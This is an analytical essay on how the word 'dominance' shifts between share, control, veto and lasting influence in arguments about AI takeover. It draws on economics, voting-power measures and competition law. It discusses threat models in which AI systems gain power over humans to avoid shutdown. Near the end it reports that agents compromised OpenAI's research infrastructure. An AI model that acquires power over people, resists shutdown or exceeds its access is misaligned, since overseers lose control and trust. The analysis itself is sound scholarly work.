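# What "dominance" means in arguments about AI and long-run power

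## How "dominance" enters arguments about AI and long-run power

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "dominance" usually means the position that certain AI systems, or the companies and states that own them, would reach if they kept growing while everyone else fell behind. Philosophers, economists, defence analysts and governments all use the word. Some fear that AI systems will dominate humanity, others worry that one country or a small class of owners will, and some governments openly want dominance for themselves.

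"Dominance" can mean several things, and a party can have one without the others. It may hold most of the world's wealth or computing power, decide what happens, be able to stop what others want to do, or have a lasting effect on the future. Many arguments use a premise about one of these to draw a conclusion about another.

### The argument in numbered steps

Without its details, the general argument runs like this:

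1. Some AI systems, or the people or states that own them, persist: nobody shuts them down, breaks them up or takes them over.
2. Their capability grows faster than that of everyone else.
3. So their share of the world's total capability grows, and given enough time it approaches the whole.
4. So they dominate.
5. So humanity faces catastrophe.

The catastrophe at step 5 is usually existential. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers both extinction and a drastically worse condition from which the survivors can never recover.

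Step 3 follows from step 2 almost by arithmetic, as long as the gap in growth rates does not close. If "dominate" only means holding nearly all of the total, step 4 follows too, because it repeats step 3 in other words. But step 5 does not follow from step 4 in that sense, because a large share in someone else's hands does not by itself harm anybody. A party would threaten humanity if it could decide what happens to people or settle how the future goes. The argument therefore uses "dominate" to mean holding a large share when it moves from step 3 to step 4, and needs it to mean having this kind of control to reach step 5.

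Growiec and Prettner offer a current version of the argument about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. Since software can be copied at no cost and run on all available hardware, they expect small differences between rival systems to compound, until "one TAI may dominate the others". They also infer from the gap in growth rates between human cognitive powers and AI capabilities that an AI takeover of key decisions would be irreversible. The first claim could be about share alone, while the second is about who decides. Growiec and Prettner do not base the takeover itself on growth. They argue that competition pushes firms to hand decisions to faster and cheaper machines, and that the systems may seek resources and authority for their own ends. Those are claims about how growth turns into control, and each can be true or false whatever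 the growth rates are. Their argument for irreversibility is weaker, because slower growth in human cognitive powers would make it hard for humans to win a contest of strength, but people sometimes withdraw authority by other means.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), make the same argument but move almost directly from speed to lasting influence. They argue that computers get faster and humans do not, so AI systems, as a new species, "would eventually have more influence over the future".

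Other writers focus on the owners of AI but disagree about whether ownership would give them lasting control. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a society with a "locked-in ruling caste", while *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owning the capital would not keep humans in charge of a competitive AI economy. They can disagree about this because ownership does not mean control by definition.

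### Four senses of the word

Each sense has a blank that the speaker must fill in before the claim means anything definite.

| Sense | A party has it when | What the speaker must state |
|---|---|---|
| Share | it holds a certain fraction of a total | which total (wealth, output, computing power, energy) and what fraction |
| Control | what it chooses is what happens, whatever the others choose | which decision |
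| Veto | it can make sure that something does not happen, even if it could not make it happen alone | what it can stop |
| Long-run shaping | the lasting outcome would have been notably different without it or its choices | which feature of the outcome |

Only one sense of "dominance" implies another. Whoever controls a decision between two or more options can also veto any one of them by choosing a different one. The example of a hypothetical company shows why no other implication holds.

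Share, control, veto power and lasting influence can belong to different people in the same company. Suppose an investor owns 90 per cent of a company in non-voting shares, with no control over its decisions and no veto. If another investor would have bought the same shares on the same terms, the investment made no lasting difference either. The founder owns only 5 per cent but controls the company because she holds most of the votes. Some of what she controls, such as the colour of the office walls, will have no lasting effect. A minority partner can veto any sale because the company's articles require his consent, but he cannot force a sale, and his veto may never matter if no buyer appears. A junior employee with no shares, decision-making power or veto changed the company's future by writing a memo that talked the founder out of a merger.

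In practice these positions often go together, and a large owner can frequently buy votes or lawyers. But we need evidence, not just definitions, to know how often this happens and under what conditions.

### Equivocation, and a test for it

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that an invalid step looks valid. For example, a football fan who missed a match hears that the home side dominated it, meaning that they had the ball for 70 per cent of the time. He reasons that the side that dominates a match wins it, so the home side must have won. But his general rule is true only if dominating means outscoring. Each premise is acceptable on some reading of "dominate", but no single reading makes both acceptable, and he doesn't notice because the word stays the same.

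Vagueness and missing premises can both be mistaken for equivocation. Commentators who argue over whether 55 per cent of possession is enough to count as dominating are dealing with vagueness, because they share a meaning of the word but disagree about where it begins to apply. A fan who says "they had the ball for 70 per cent of the match, so they probably won" has left out the premise that sides which keep the ball tend to score more, which anyone can check against the results.

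Claims about AI are often both vague and equivocal. Magnus Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, points out that "dominated by" can mean any degree of power from "mostly in power", which is true of an elected government, to "absolutely in power", which on a strong definition is far from true even of North Korea's government. He adds that how much power a ruler has is separate from how the ruler exercises it, democratically or not. He criticises people who move quickly from "AI will dominate the future" to favouring one research programme, because the premise is compatible with slow or fast change and with many scattered systems or just one. An argument can also fail by shifting between degrees of power, if its premise supports only "mostly" but its conclusion requires "absolutely".

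A reader can test for equivocation by replacing "dominance" with its exact sense at each occurrence, filling in its blank, and checking whether the step still holds. With "share of capability" in both places, step 4 of the general argument follows from step 3, but step 5 no longer follows from step 4. With "control over the decisions that settle humanity's fate" in both places, step 5 becomes much more plausible, but step 4 is unsupported. Keeping both steps requires a bridging premise, for instance that a party with nearly all the capability can turn it into command over everyone else. That premise might well be true. A failed step shows where the author needs evidence, and an argument that looked confused may have an unstated but quite defensible premise.

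Even then, showing that machines have taken over many human tasks would not be enough to establish step 5. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but lose influence over where civilisation is going, and counts it as existential only if the loss is extensive and permanent.

Some authors explicitly state the step from a large share to control, so readers can dispute whether it is true. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace and two co-authors wrote in 2024, starts from the premise that AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions. People will therefore hand most decisions to them, and the systems will be able to take others that nobody handed over. The paper then gives, as a numbered premise, that if AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control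 of the future. "Most decisions" refers to a share of the total number of decisions. A manager who delegates thousands of routine choices and keeps the few that bind all the rest has given away most decisions but not much control. AI Impacts list a similar counterargument, that owning software far superior to them does not generally seem to disempower people, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes.

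### Power-to and power-over

Bales (2024) has already examined "power" in this way. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a working paper accepted by *The Philosophical Quarterly*, considers the simple argument that humans will probably lose power because AI systems will gain it, and whenever one party gains power another loses it.

Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the second is thereby disempowered. Bales would not say the same of basketball players whose coach has power over them, if the coach is good and they consent to that power and gain from it. One party can gain power-to without reducing anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients.

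The reason to expect AI systems to gain power is that money, technology and energy help with almost any goal, so systems with goals would tend to collect them. This is a claim about power-to, while "one party's gain is another's loss" is a claim about power-over. The simple argument is invalid when the two notions are separated, and Bales says that the original relied on an equivocation.

He then finds two better versions. One is that AI systems would acquire power over humans as well, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting the systems down and building rivals. This requires systems strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to still have something to gain or fear from them, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force must also serve the systems better than trade. Bales thinks this is far from certain, since humans could retaliate with whatever AI they still control.

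The other version relies only on power-to. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, so a system that collects them may leave less for everyone else, and it may use what it has in ways that make the world less hospitable. This version doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it depends heavily on whether AI systems will have goals so large and long-range that they never have enough resources.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if we accept the assumptions of its best-known defenders, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He also divides human disempowerment into three forms, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) relates to its own notion of losing control.

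His two notions do not match the four senses exactly. Power-over is close to control of other people's decisions, but power-to differs from share because it is an amount rather than a fraction. Shares add up to one, as the simple argument requires, so whatever one party gains the others must lose. But a party's share can fall while its power-to grows. Someone who holds half of 100 units and later a quarter of 300 has gone from 50 units to 75. An author who argues that humans must lose because shares add up to one has shown that humans' share falls, but not that they will be able to do less.

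### The word in current use

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three camps and names one of them the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains) will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

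On this argument, a small lead in AI grows into command over rivals. Once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's progress speeds up and no rival can catch up. The same systems develop new weapons, which eventually let the leader disable its opponents' defences cheaply and force every other AI programme to stop. "Dominance" here means control over decisions that other states now make for themselves. The step from lead to control depends on a military forecast, which may be wrong, but not on using "dominance" in two senses.

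The claim that "the state dominates" depends on the builders keeping superintelligence under their own control. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine deny that the builders could do this, and adherents of the replacement doctrine doubt that AI will overturn existing economics and geopolitics at all. The claim could also fail through what the paper calls "snap coups", in which whoever commands the superintelligence pushes aside the government that paid for it.

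In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) of the research organisation RAND uses the word more narrowly. He models two competing blocs and asks when an early lead in AI becomes economic dominance, which he treats as a self-reinforcing gap in productivity and income that the follower can no longer close by any feasible policy. The gap grows without limit in some simulations, while in others the spread of technology closes it. He uses a hundredfold income gap as the cut-off for severe cases. If the two blocs had equal populations, a gap of that size would leave the leader with 100/101 of their joint income, or about 99 per cent. Dominance in this sense is a share of income, together with a claim that the share will last. Sytsma distinguishes the capacity for dominance from the political intent to exercise it. His model includes technology, deployment, hardware and capital, but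 it doesn't address whether the poorer bloc's government would have to take orders.

Governments use the word even more loosely. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* that the Trump administration was laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance" and for "global dominance through technology exports". Its evidence is a comparison of countries on investment, performance and adoption, in which the United States ranks first on most measures. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The paper also gives an estimate of $56 billion for China's public spending on AI in 2025, so the size of the American lead depends a good deal on which spending is counted. The Council largely leaves AI that could perform all human intellectual tasks out of its analysis, although the dominance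 doctrine starts from that technology.

Someone who cites the investment figures as proof of American dominance, and then promises or warns that a dominant power will set the terms for everyone else, reasons like the football fan. The investment figures don't show that the United States will have that power, though the military forecast might.

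## Dominance as a share of resources

A share is a fraction of some total, and the choice of total can change who comes first. Imagine a world with only three parties, who hold these percentages:

| | Wealth | Yearly output | Computing power | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | 60 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| Manufacturer | 25 | 60 | 9 | 65 |
| Data-centre operator | 15 | 25 | 90 | 30 |

Each of the three could claim to dominate. Wealth is what a party's possessions would sell for at one moment, and output is the value of what it produces over a year. Land can be worth a great deal while producing little this year. Computing power and energy are physical quantities, which we can measure without knowing any prices.

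A price change can therefore alter one share without affecting another. If the operator's wealth is all in chips and the price of chips halves, its share of wealth falls from 15 to about 8 per cent, assuming the others' wealth stays the same, but it still has 90 per cent of the computing power.

The speaker also has to say who holds the resource. If one company owns a data centre and a second rents it to run an AI system, the owner, the renter and the AI system could all count as having the same computing power. "AI systems hold most of the world's computing power" might mean only that people use most of that power to run AI. The general argument's third step is about total capability, which has no agreed unit, so anyone testing that step must first substitute a measurable total.

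### How a growth gap becomes a share

Suppose that two parties, A and B, own everything between them. A starts with A₀ and grows at a constant rate gA, while B starts with B₀ and grows at gB. After t years A has A₀e^(gA·t) and B has B₀e^(gB·t). If s is A's share of the total, then B's share is 1 − s, and the ratio of the two shares, which gamblers would call A's odds, is

s/(1 − s) = (A₀/B₀) · e^((gA − gB)t)

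So A's odds grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between the two growth rates. If the gap stays positive and constant, A's share approaches 100 per cent without ever reaching it.

For example, suppose A starts with 1 per cent of the total and B has the rest. A grows at 15 per cent a year and B at 5 per cent, both compounded continuously, so over a full year A grows by about 16.2 per cent and B by about 5.1. The ratio of A's resources to B's starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 1 to 1 for A to hold half. That takes ln(99)/0.10 years, or about 46. Going from half to 99 per cent takes about another 46 years.

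| Year | A's wealth | B's wealth | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| about 46 | 985 | 985 | 50% |
| about 92 | 970,299 | 9,801 | 99% |

A's share rises slowly at first, taking about 24 years to reach 10 per cent. By the end, B's share has fallen from nearly everything to almost nothing, yet B is 99 times richer than at the start.

The formula contains only the gap between the growth rates, so the same shares can go with a very different outcome for B. If A grows at 5 per cent a year while B shrinks at 5 per cent, the gap is again 10 points, and A again reaches half after about 46 years and 99 per cent after about 92. But B falls from 99 units to 1 over those 92 years. Someone who knows only that B's share has dropped to 1 per cent can't tell whether B has become 99 times richer or 99 times poorer.

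Relative wealth still matters to B for anything in fixed supply. Suppose A and B always spend the same fraction of their wealth on renting land, and nobody can make more land. Each then gets land in proportion to its share of wealth, so in the first example B's share of the land falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. If the prices of manufactured goods hold steady, B can buy 99 times as many of them as before, but it loses nearly all of its land. Whether B is better off depends on how much of what it needs is in fixed supply, as land is. Bales's worry that AI systems might leave less land and energy for everyone else is about goods of this kind.

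### When faster growth is not enough

A party that persists and grows faster than others, as in the first two steps of the general argument, may still never hold a large share of resources, because the gap in growth rates may close.

Suppose A again starts with 1 per cent and a 10-point lead in growth rate, but the lead halves every ten years, to 5 points after ten years and 2.5 after twenty. The lead summed over all future years is then finite, at 0.10 × 10/ln 2, or about 1.44. A's odds can therefore rise by a factor of at most e^1.44, or about 4.2, and A's share never passes about 4 per cent, even though nobody shuts A down and it grows faster than B every year.

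A passes half only if its lead adds up over time to more than ln 99, or about 4.6. If the lead starts at 10 points and halves at regular intervals, each halving has to take more than about 32 years.

Even a lead that shrinks towards zero can eventually give A nearly all the resources, if it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose that after t years the lead is 0.10/(1 + t/10). This lead also starts at 10 points and falls to 5 after ten years, but its sum over time grows without limit, so A's share approaches 100 per cent, although A needs 980 years to reach half. Over the first decade an observer could hardly tell this path from the one on which A never passes 4 per cent. A decade of rapid growth is therefore weak evidence about anyone's eventual share, unless we also know what sustains the lead.

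Followers can often close the gap by copying a leader's technology, as they do in some of Sytsma's simulations. A lead could also widen, for example if growth sped up with size, as some writers on AI expect it to. The formula doesn't show which will happen.

A third party that starts with 0.1 per cent and grows at 20 per cent a year would overtake A after about 46 years, just when A would otherwise have reached half. So "faster than everyone else" has to include everyone who will ever enter, even those too small to notice today.

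### The most patient family

How fast each party's resources grow depends partly on how much it saves. Economists have long asked who ends up with everything if some people are more patient than others.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. A family with a discount rate of 5 per cent gives satisfaction a year from now about 5 per cent less weight than satisfaction today. If it can earn more than 5 per cent interest, it gains by waiting, so it saves. If it earns less, it runs down its capital. Ramsey also assumed that the amount of labour is constant, that nobody can live on less than a certain minimum, and that some finite income gives the greatest possible satisfaction, which he called bliss.

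In the equilibrium of Ramsey's model, every family's spending is constant. Families with a discount rate below the interest rate get richer until they reach bliss, and families with a higher discount rate get poorer until they reach the minimum. This leaves two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Later economists mostly dropped bliss and assumed that more consumption always adds some satisfaction. The interest rate then can't stay above the lowest discount rate in society, because the most patient family would keep saving, and adding capital lowers its return. Interest settles at that family's discount rate, which is too low to make saving worthwhile for everyone else, so they hold no capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved this version of Ramsey's conjecture for an economy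 in a steady state where households can't borrow against their future wages.

*On Ramsey's conjecture*, by Mitra and Sorger, proves that an economy with one sector, finitely many households and no borrowing moves towards the same steady state from any starting point. A proof about the steady state alone would not show this. The most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, which is a stronger result than in the growth formula, where A's share only approaches 100 per cent.

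But a household that owns all the capital does not receive all the income, because in these models the other households still earn wages. If there are 100 households with equal wages and a third of national income goes to owners of capital, the most patient household owns all the capital and receives about 34 per cent of the income. The other 99 share the remaining 66 per cent. Wages would no longer give them that share if machines did all the work, which is the case that Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel examine.

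The result also depends on each family behaving as a single saver for ever. Ramsey considered the case where people take no interest in their heirs, start their working lives with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people would then save while they were young, but each group of savers would hold a constant amount of capital on average, and no group would end up with everything. He also warned that even in the simple case where families live for ever and are all equally patient, the economy might take centuries to reach equilibrium, or might only ever approach it.

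Newcomers can change the result here too. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* assumes that new families keep arriving with no wealth and that existing families don't save on their behalf. In some cases the most patient still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient families keep some of it. This second outcome may occur because a steady flow of people without capital keeps capital scarce. The interest rate can then stay above the most patient family's discount rate, so slightly less patient families also find it worth saving.

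### The trader with the most accurate beliefs

Families might also differ in how well they predict the future. Economists have often argued that markets transfer money from people with false beliefs to people with true ones, so that those who predict accurately end up with the wealth. This is called the market selection hypothesis.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event. They proved that if traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, the traders with false beliefs lose everything in the long run.

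*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives a simple example that works like the growth formula. Each period brings one of two outcomes, say rain or sun, and traders can bet on either. Each trader consumes a fixed fraction of her wealth and bets the rest on rain and sun in proportion to the probabilities she gives them. When it rains, the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to rain.

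For example, if the true chance of rain is 50 per cent, and Ann estimates it at 50 per cent and Bob at 60, then rain multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.5/0.6, and sun multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. She gains more from sun than she loses from rain, so the logarithm of the ratio rises by about 0.02 per period on average. Ann's better judgement therefore has the same effect as growing about 2 percentage points faster per period. If she starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, she can expect to hold half after about 225 periods, though luck could make this happen sooner or later.

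Patience and accuracy can compensate for each other. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of her discount factor minus a measure of how far her beliefs are from the truth. The discount factor is the weight a trader puts on the next period relative to this one, so a patient trader has a factor close to 1. Any trader whose index is below the highest loses everything in the long run. If Ann's factor is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.98, Bob wins despite his false beliefs, because his greater saving outweighs his bad bets. If all traders are equally patient and all are wrong, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth survives.

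A party that takes large risks to grow quickly can have higher expected growth than a more cautious one and still end up with almost nothing. Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that a correct bet returns twice the stake. In every round, Carol bets 60 per cent of her money on heads and the rest on tails, while Dave bets 90 per cent of his on heads and the rest on tails. Carol's wealth is multiplied by 1.2 or 0.8 each round, an expected gain of 4 per cent. Dave's is multiplied by 1.8 or 0.2, an expected gain of 16 per cent. Over many rounds, however, Carol's wealth will almost certainly grow by about 2 per cent a round, while Dave's shrinks by about 25 per cent. Dave's high average comes from a few very lucky runs that he will almost certainly not have.

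Blume and Easley's theorem needs complete markets, and real markets are incomplete. If some traders are far too optimistic about an asset, they may push its price so high that a well-informed trader prefers to consume now rather than save. This is the right choice for her, but she saves too little to keep her share and eventually loses everything. In a complete market she could have bet directly against the optimists' mistake.

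The theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, whereas arguments about AI usually start from rapid growth. When the total can grow without limit, the shape of each trader's preferences also affects the outcome, and Blume and Easley give a case in which a trader who would have lost everything in a bounded economy ends up with nearly all the consumption. In their theorem, a trader "vanishes" if her consumption falls to zero. A vanishing share implies vanishing consumption when the total can't grow, but not necessarily when it can, as in the example where B became 99 times richer. Blume and Easley (2010) add in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that selection can also fail if, for example, the people with the best judgement are the least patient.

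Even persistence is hard to secure when a firm does what is best for its owners. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays the rest to its owners, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving for ever.

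### Who gives orders

These theorems are about shares of wealth, not who gives orders. Blume and Easley write that one trader with an especially successful rule for saving and investing "eventually controls all the wealth in the economy", which here means that his share approaches 100 per cent. Like every other trader, he decides what to do with his own money and has no means of deciding anything for the others.

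The models leave out everything that could turn an owner's wealth into command over other people. People in them choose how much to consume, how much to save and which claims to buy. They don't vote, pass laws, hire one another's soldiers or confiscate property, and every trade is voluntary. Contracts hold forever without courts or police to enforce them. In a real society somebody has to enforce them, and whoever does has a kind of power over the owner. Someone who argues from "the most patient will own everything" to "the most patient will rule" therefore has to explain why the enforcers would keep protecting the owner's property and why they would also obey him.

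Wealth gives traders influence over prices. In the example with rain and sun, the price of each bet is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so a trader with nearly all the wealth comes close to setting it. In some models, though, traders can keep moving prices after losing nearly all their wealth.

### A dominant position in competition law

European Union competition law has had to distinguish share from power in practice. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, so the courts had to decide what counts as one. In *United Brands v Commission*, a 1978 case about the company that sold Chiquita bananas, the European Court of Justice defined dominance as economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition because it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and ultimately consumers.

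This defines dominance as a kind of power, but one narrower than control over what other people do. An independent firm can raise its price without losing so much business that it regrets it, but it can't order a rival to close. The Court used market share as evidence. United Brands sold between 40 and 45 per cent of the bananas in the countries concerned, but the Court did not treat that alone as enough to decide whether the company was dominant. It also considered that United Brands had several times the share of its nearest rival, its own plantations and ships, and a strong brand.

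The parties also disagreed about the total. United Brands argued that bananas compete with other fresh fruit, which would have made its share much smaller. The Court held that bananas were a separate market, partly because very young, old and sick people could not easily replace them with other fruit.

The Court gave share more weight in AKZO, a 1991 case about a chemical company that had cut its prices to drive out a smaller competitor. It held that a very large market share is in itself evidence of a dominant position, barring exceptional circumstances, and that 50 per cent was large enough. A company above that level can still try to show that it is not dominant.

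The Commission kept this approach in its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Adoption Of The Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuses Under Article 102 TFEU*, a share of 50 per cent or more counts as evidence of dominance if the company has held it over time, and the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below 40 per cent. It may still find dominance below that level if, for example, customers depend on the company or its competitors can't expand their capacity. *Presumptions Retained But Reframed* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, lists barriers to entry and buyers' bargaining power among the other factors. So a company with 60 per cent of a market might rebut the evidence of dominance by showing that large rivals could enter within months and that its few customers are powerful enough to make them do so. A company with 35 per cent might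 be dominant because its customers can't switch to another supplier.

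## Dominance as control over key decisions

A party has control when what it chooses is what happens. This control is not proportional to the party's share. A gain of two percentage points can take a party from no control to full control, and a further gain of forty may add nothing.

### Votes and voting power

Shareholders' meetings and some legislatures use weighted voting, in which members cast different numbers of votes. Suppose three shareholders, Ivo, Jana and Karl, hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes, and a proposal needs 51 per cent to pass.

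The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each member's count is the number of coalitions that have enough votes to win but would lose if that member left. A member's index is their count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure makes it lose |
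|---|---|---|
| Ivo and Jana | 98 | both |
| Ivo and Karl | 51 | both |
| Jana and Karl | 51 | both |
| all three | 100 | none |

Each shareholder counts twice out of a total of six, so each has an index of one third. Karl has as much voting power with 2 per cent as each of the others has with 49, and nobody has control.

Now suppose Ivo buys two points from Jana, so that the holdings are 51, 47 and 2. A coalition now wins if and only if it includes Ivo, so his index is 1 and the others' is 0. He controls every decision that needs a simple majority, and buying more shares would bring him more dividends but no more control over those decisions. Karl still has his 2 per cent, but he has lost all his voting power through a trade between the other two.

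Banzhaf used this reasoning in 1965 to criticise the governing board of Nassau County in New York. Its six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal, but none of them could reach 16 with only the three smaller members. So the smaller members, who together had a sixth of the votes, could never change a result.

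The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is fair for judging the rules but doesn't predict actual votes well. If Ivo and Jana always vote together, Karl has no influence, and if they always disagree, he decides every vote. Another measure, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, counts how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time, across every possible order. It also gives Ivo, Jana and Karl a third each at 49, 49 and 2, but the two measures can differ for larger bodies.

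According to the general argument about AI, one party's share will approach the whole. If votes are proportional to shares and a majority decides, that party takes control as soon as its share passes half. Before then, its power depends on how the others divide the rest. A party with 40 per cent has no voting power against a single rival with 60, but it will practically always get its way against sixty rivals with 1 per cent each if they vote independently and are as likely to vote yes as no.

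### Small stakes that control, and owners who do not

Companies can also separate votes from ownership on purpose. Meta, which owns Facebook, has one class of shares with one vote each and another with ten. In 2025 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held nearly all the ten-vote shares, which made up about 13.5 per cent of the company's stock and gave him about 61 per cent of the votes. He could sell shares until he held about 9.1 per cent of the stock and still have a majority of the votes. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he can defeat such proposals alone.

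A chain of companies, or pyramid, can have the same effect without special shares. Suppose a family owns 51 per cent of a holding company, which owns 51 per cent of a second company, which owns 51 per cent of a manufacturer. The family chooses the holding company's board, which chooses the second company's board, which chooses the manufacturer's. But the family's share of the manufacturer's profits is only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 per cent. With two more such companies in the chain, it would be about 3.5 per cent.

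Ownership can also come without control. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in thousands of companies on behalf of the Norwegian people, but the central bank manages the fund and votes those shares. No individual Norwegian can sell part of the fund or tell the bank how to vote, though Norwegians together elect the parliament that sets the fund's rules. Members of a company pension scheme often have even less say over the trustees who invest their savings.

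A forecast that people will own the AI economy leaves open who will run it. Owners who hand management to someone else, human or AI, may keep the right to dismiss the manager, but that right is useful only if they can recognise bad management and have someone better to appoint.

### A class of owners is not an agent

Only an agent can control a decision, and an agent can be a single person or system, or a group that coordinates well enough to act as one. A class is just a set of parties with something in common. People born between January and June, for example, own roughly half the world's wealth but have never decided anything together. Similarly, AI systems could hold most resources while being thousands of rivals, none of which controlled a key decision.

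How much control AI systems get from 90 per cent of the votes depends on whether they vote together. Suppose that 90 AI systems have one vote each, that people have 10 votes, always cast as a bloc, and that a proposal needs 51 of the 100 votes. If each system votes independently and is as likely to vote yes as no, the human bloc settles the result about 70 per cent of the time, and any one system does so about 5 per cent of the time. If all 90 systems vote together, the human votes never affect the result. The example overstates human influence, because people rarely vote as a bloc.

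Claims that AI is "concentrated" can be ambiguous in the same way. They could mean that a few companies develop all the leading models, that a few companies run them as a service for everybody else, or that a few parties direct what the systems do. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a handful of developers could release models that thousands of firms run on their own computers, or a handful of providers could serve billions of users who each choose their own tasks. At present, a few companies develop the most advanced models and large providers run much of the service, but a great many users decide what the systems work on.

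People who fear that the world's AI systems will act as one and seize power assume that control over what the systems do will be concentrated. The dominance of a few firms in development is weak evidence for that, since their customers may use the systems for conflicting purposes. But spreading control among many users protects people only to the extent that users' instructions determine what the systems do. Millions of copies of one model have had the same training, and if that training gave them a shared goal that nobody intended, they might act alike without communicating. The developer may also be able to change or withdraw the model for all its users at once. The developer can therefore control what kind of system people use even when users control its daily tasks.

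### Who decides in the laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures are the best current evidence that AI's share of the work can grow much faster than its control over that work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Yet Anthropic still considers Claude much worse than people at choosing goals.

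One of its experiments separates the two clearly. Agents based on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents had no say over what counted as success. Their result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

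In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that rates how far it has automated its research, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means level 4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

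Like "dominates", the word "leads" is easily used in more than one sense. A person who leads a research project normally decides what it is for, but at level 4 somebody else has already decided that. Ghaffary goes a little further in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writing that Claude drives the work. Level 5 includes a good deal of control. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would identify a problem, work out a solution, then develop, test and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at level 5.

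OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore put in about 76 per cent of the combined working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI writes that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

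It also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of it. This is weaker evidence of human control than it may appear, because the amount of text is a poor measure of its importance. A one-sentence instruction to abandon a project can affect months of work.

OpenAI's attempts to stop some of its own work provide better evidence. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, a new model it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. So people at OpenAI could restrict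 a particular model, but doing so hardly reduced the total amount of training, because researchers found other uses for the chips.

All these figures come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to advertise their progress and to reassure the public that people are in charge. The measures are also rough. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and it used Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded.

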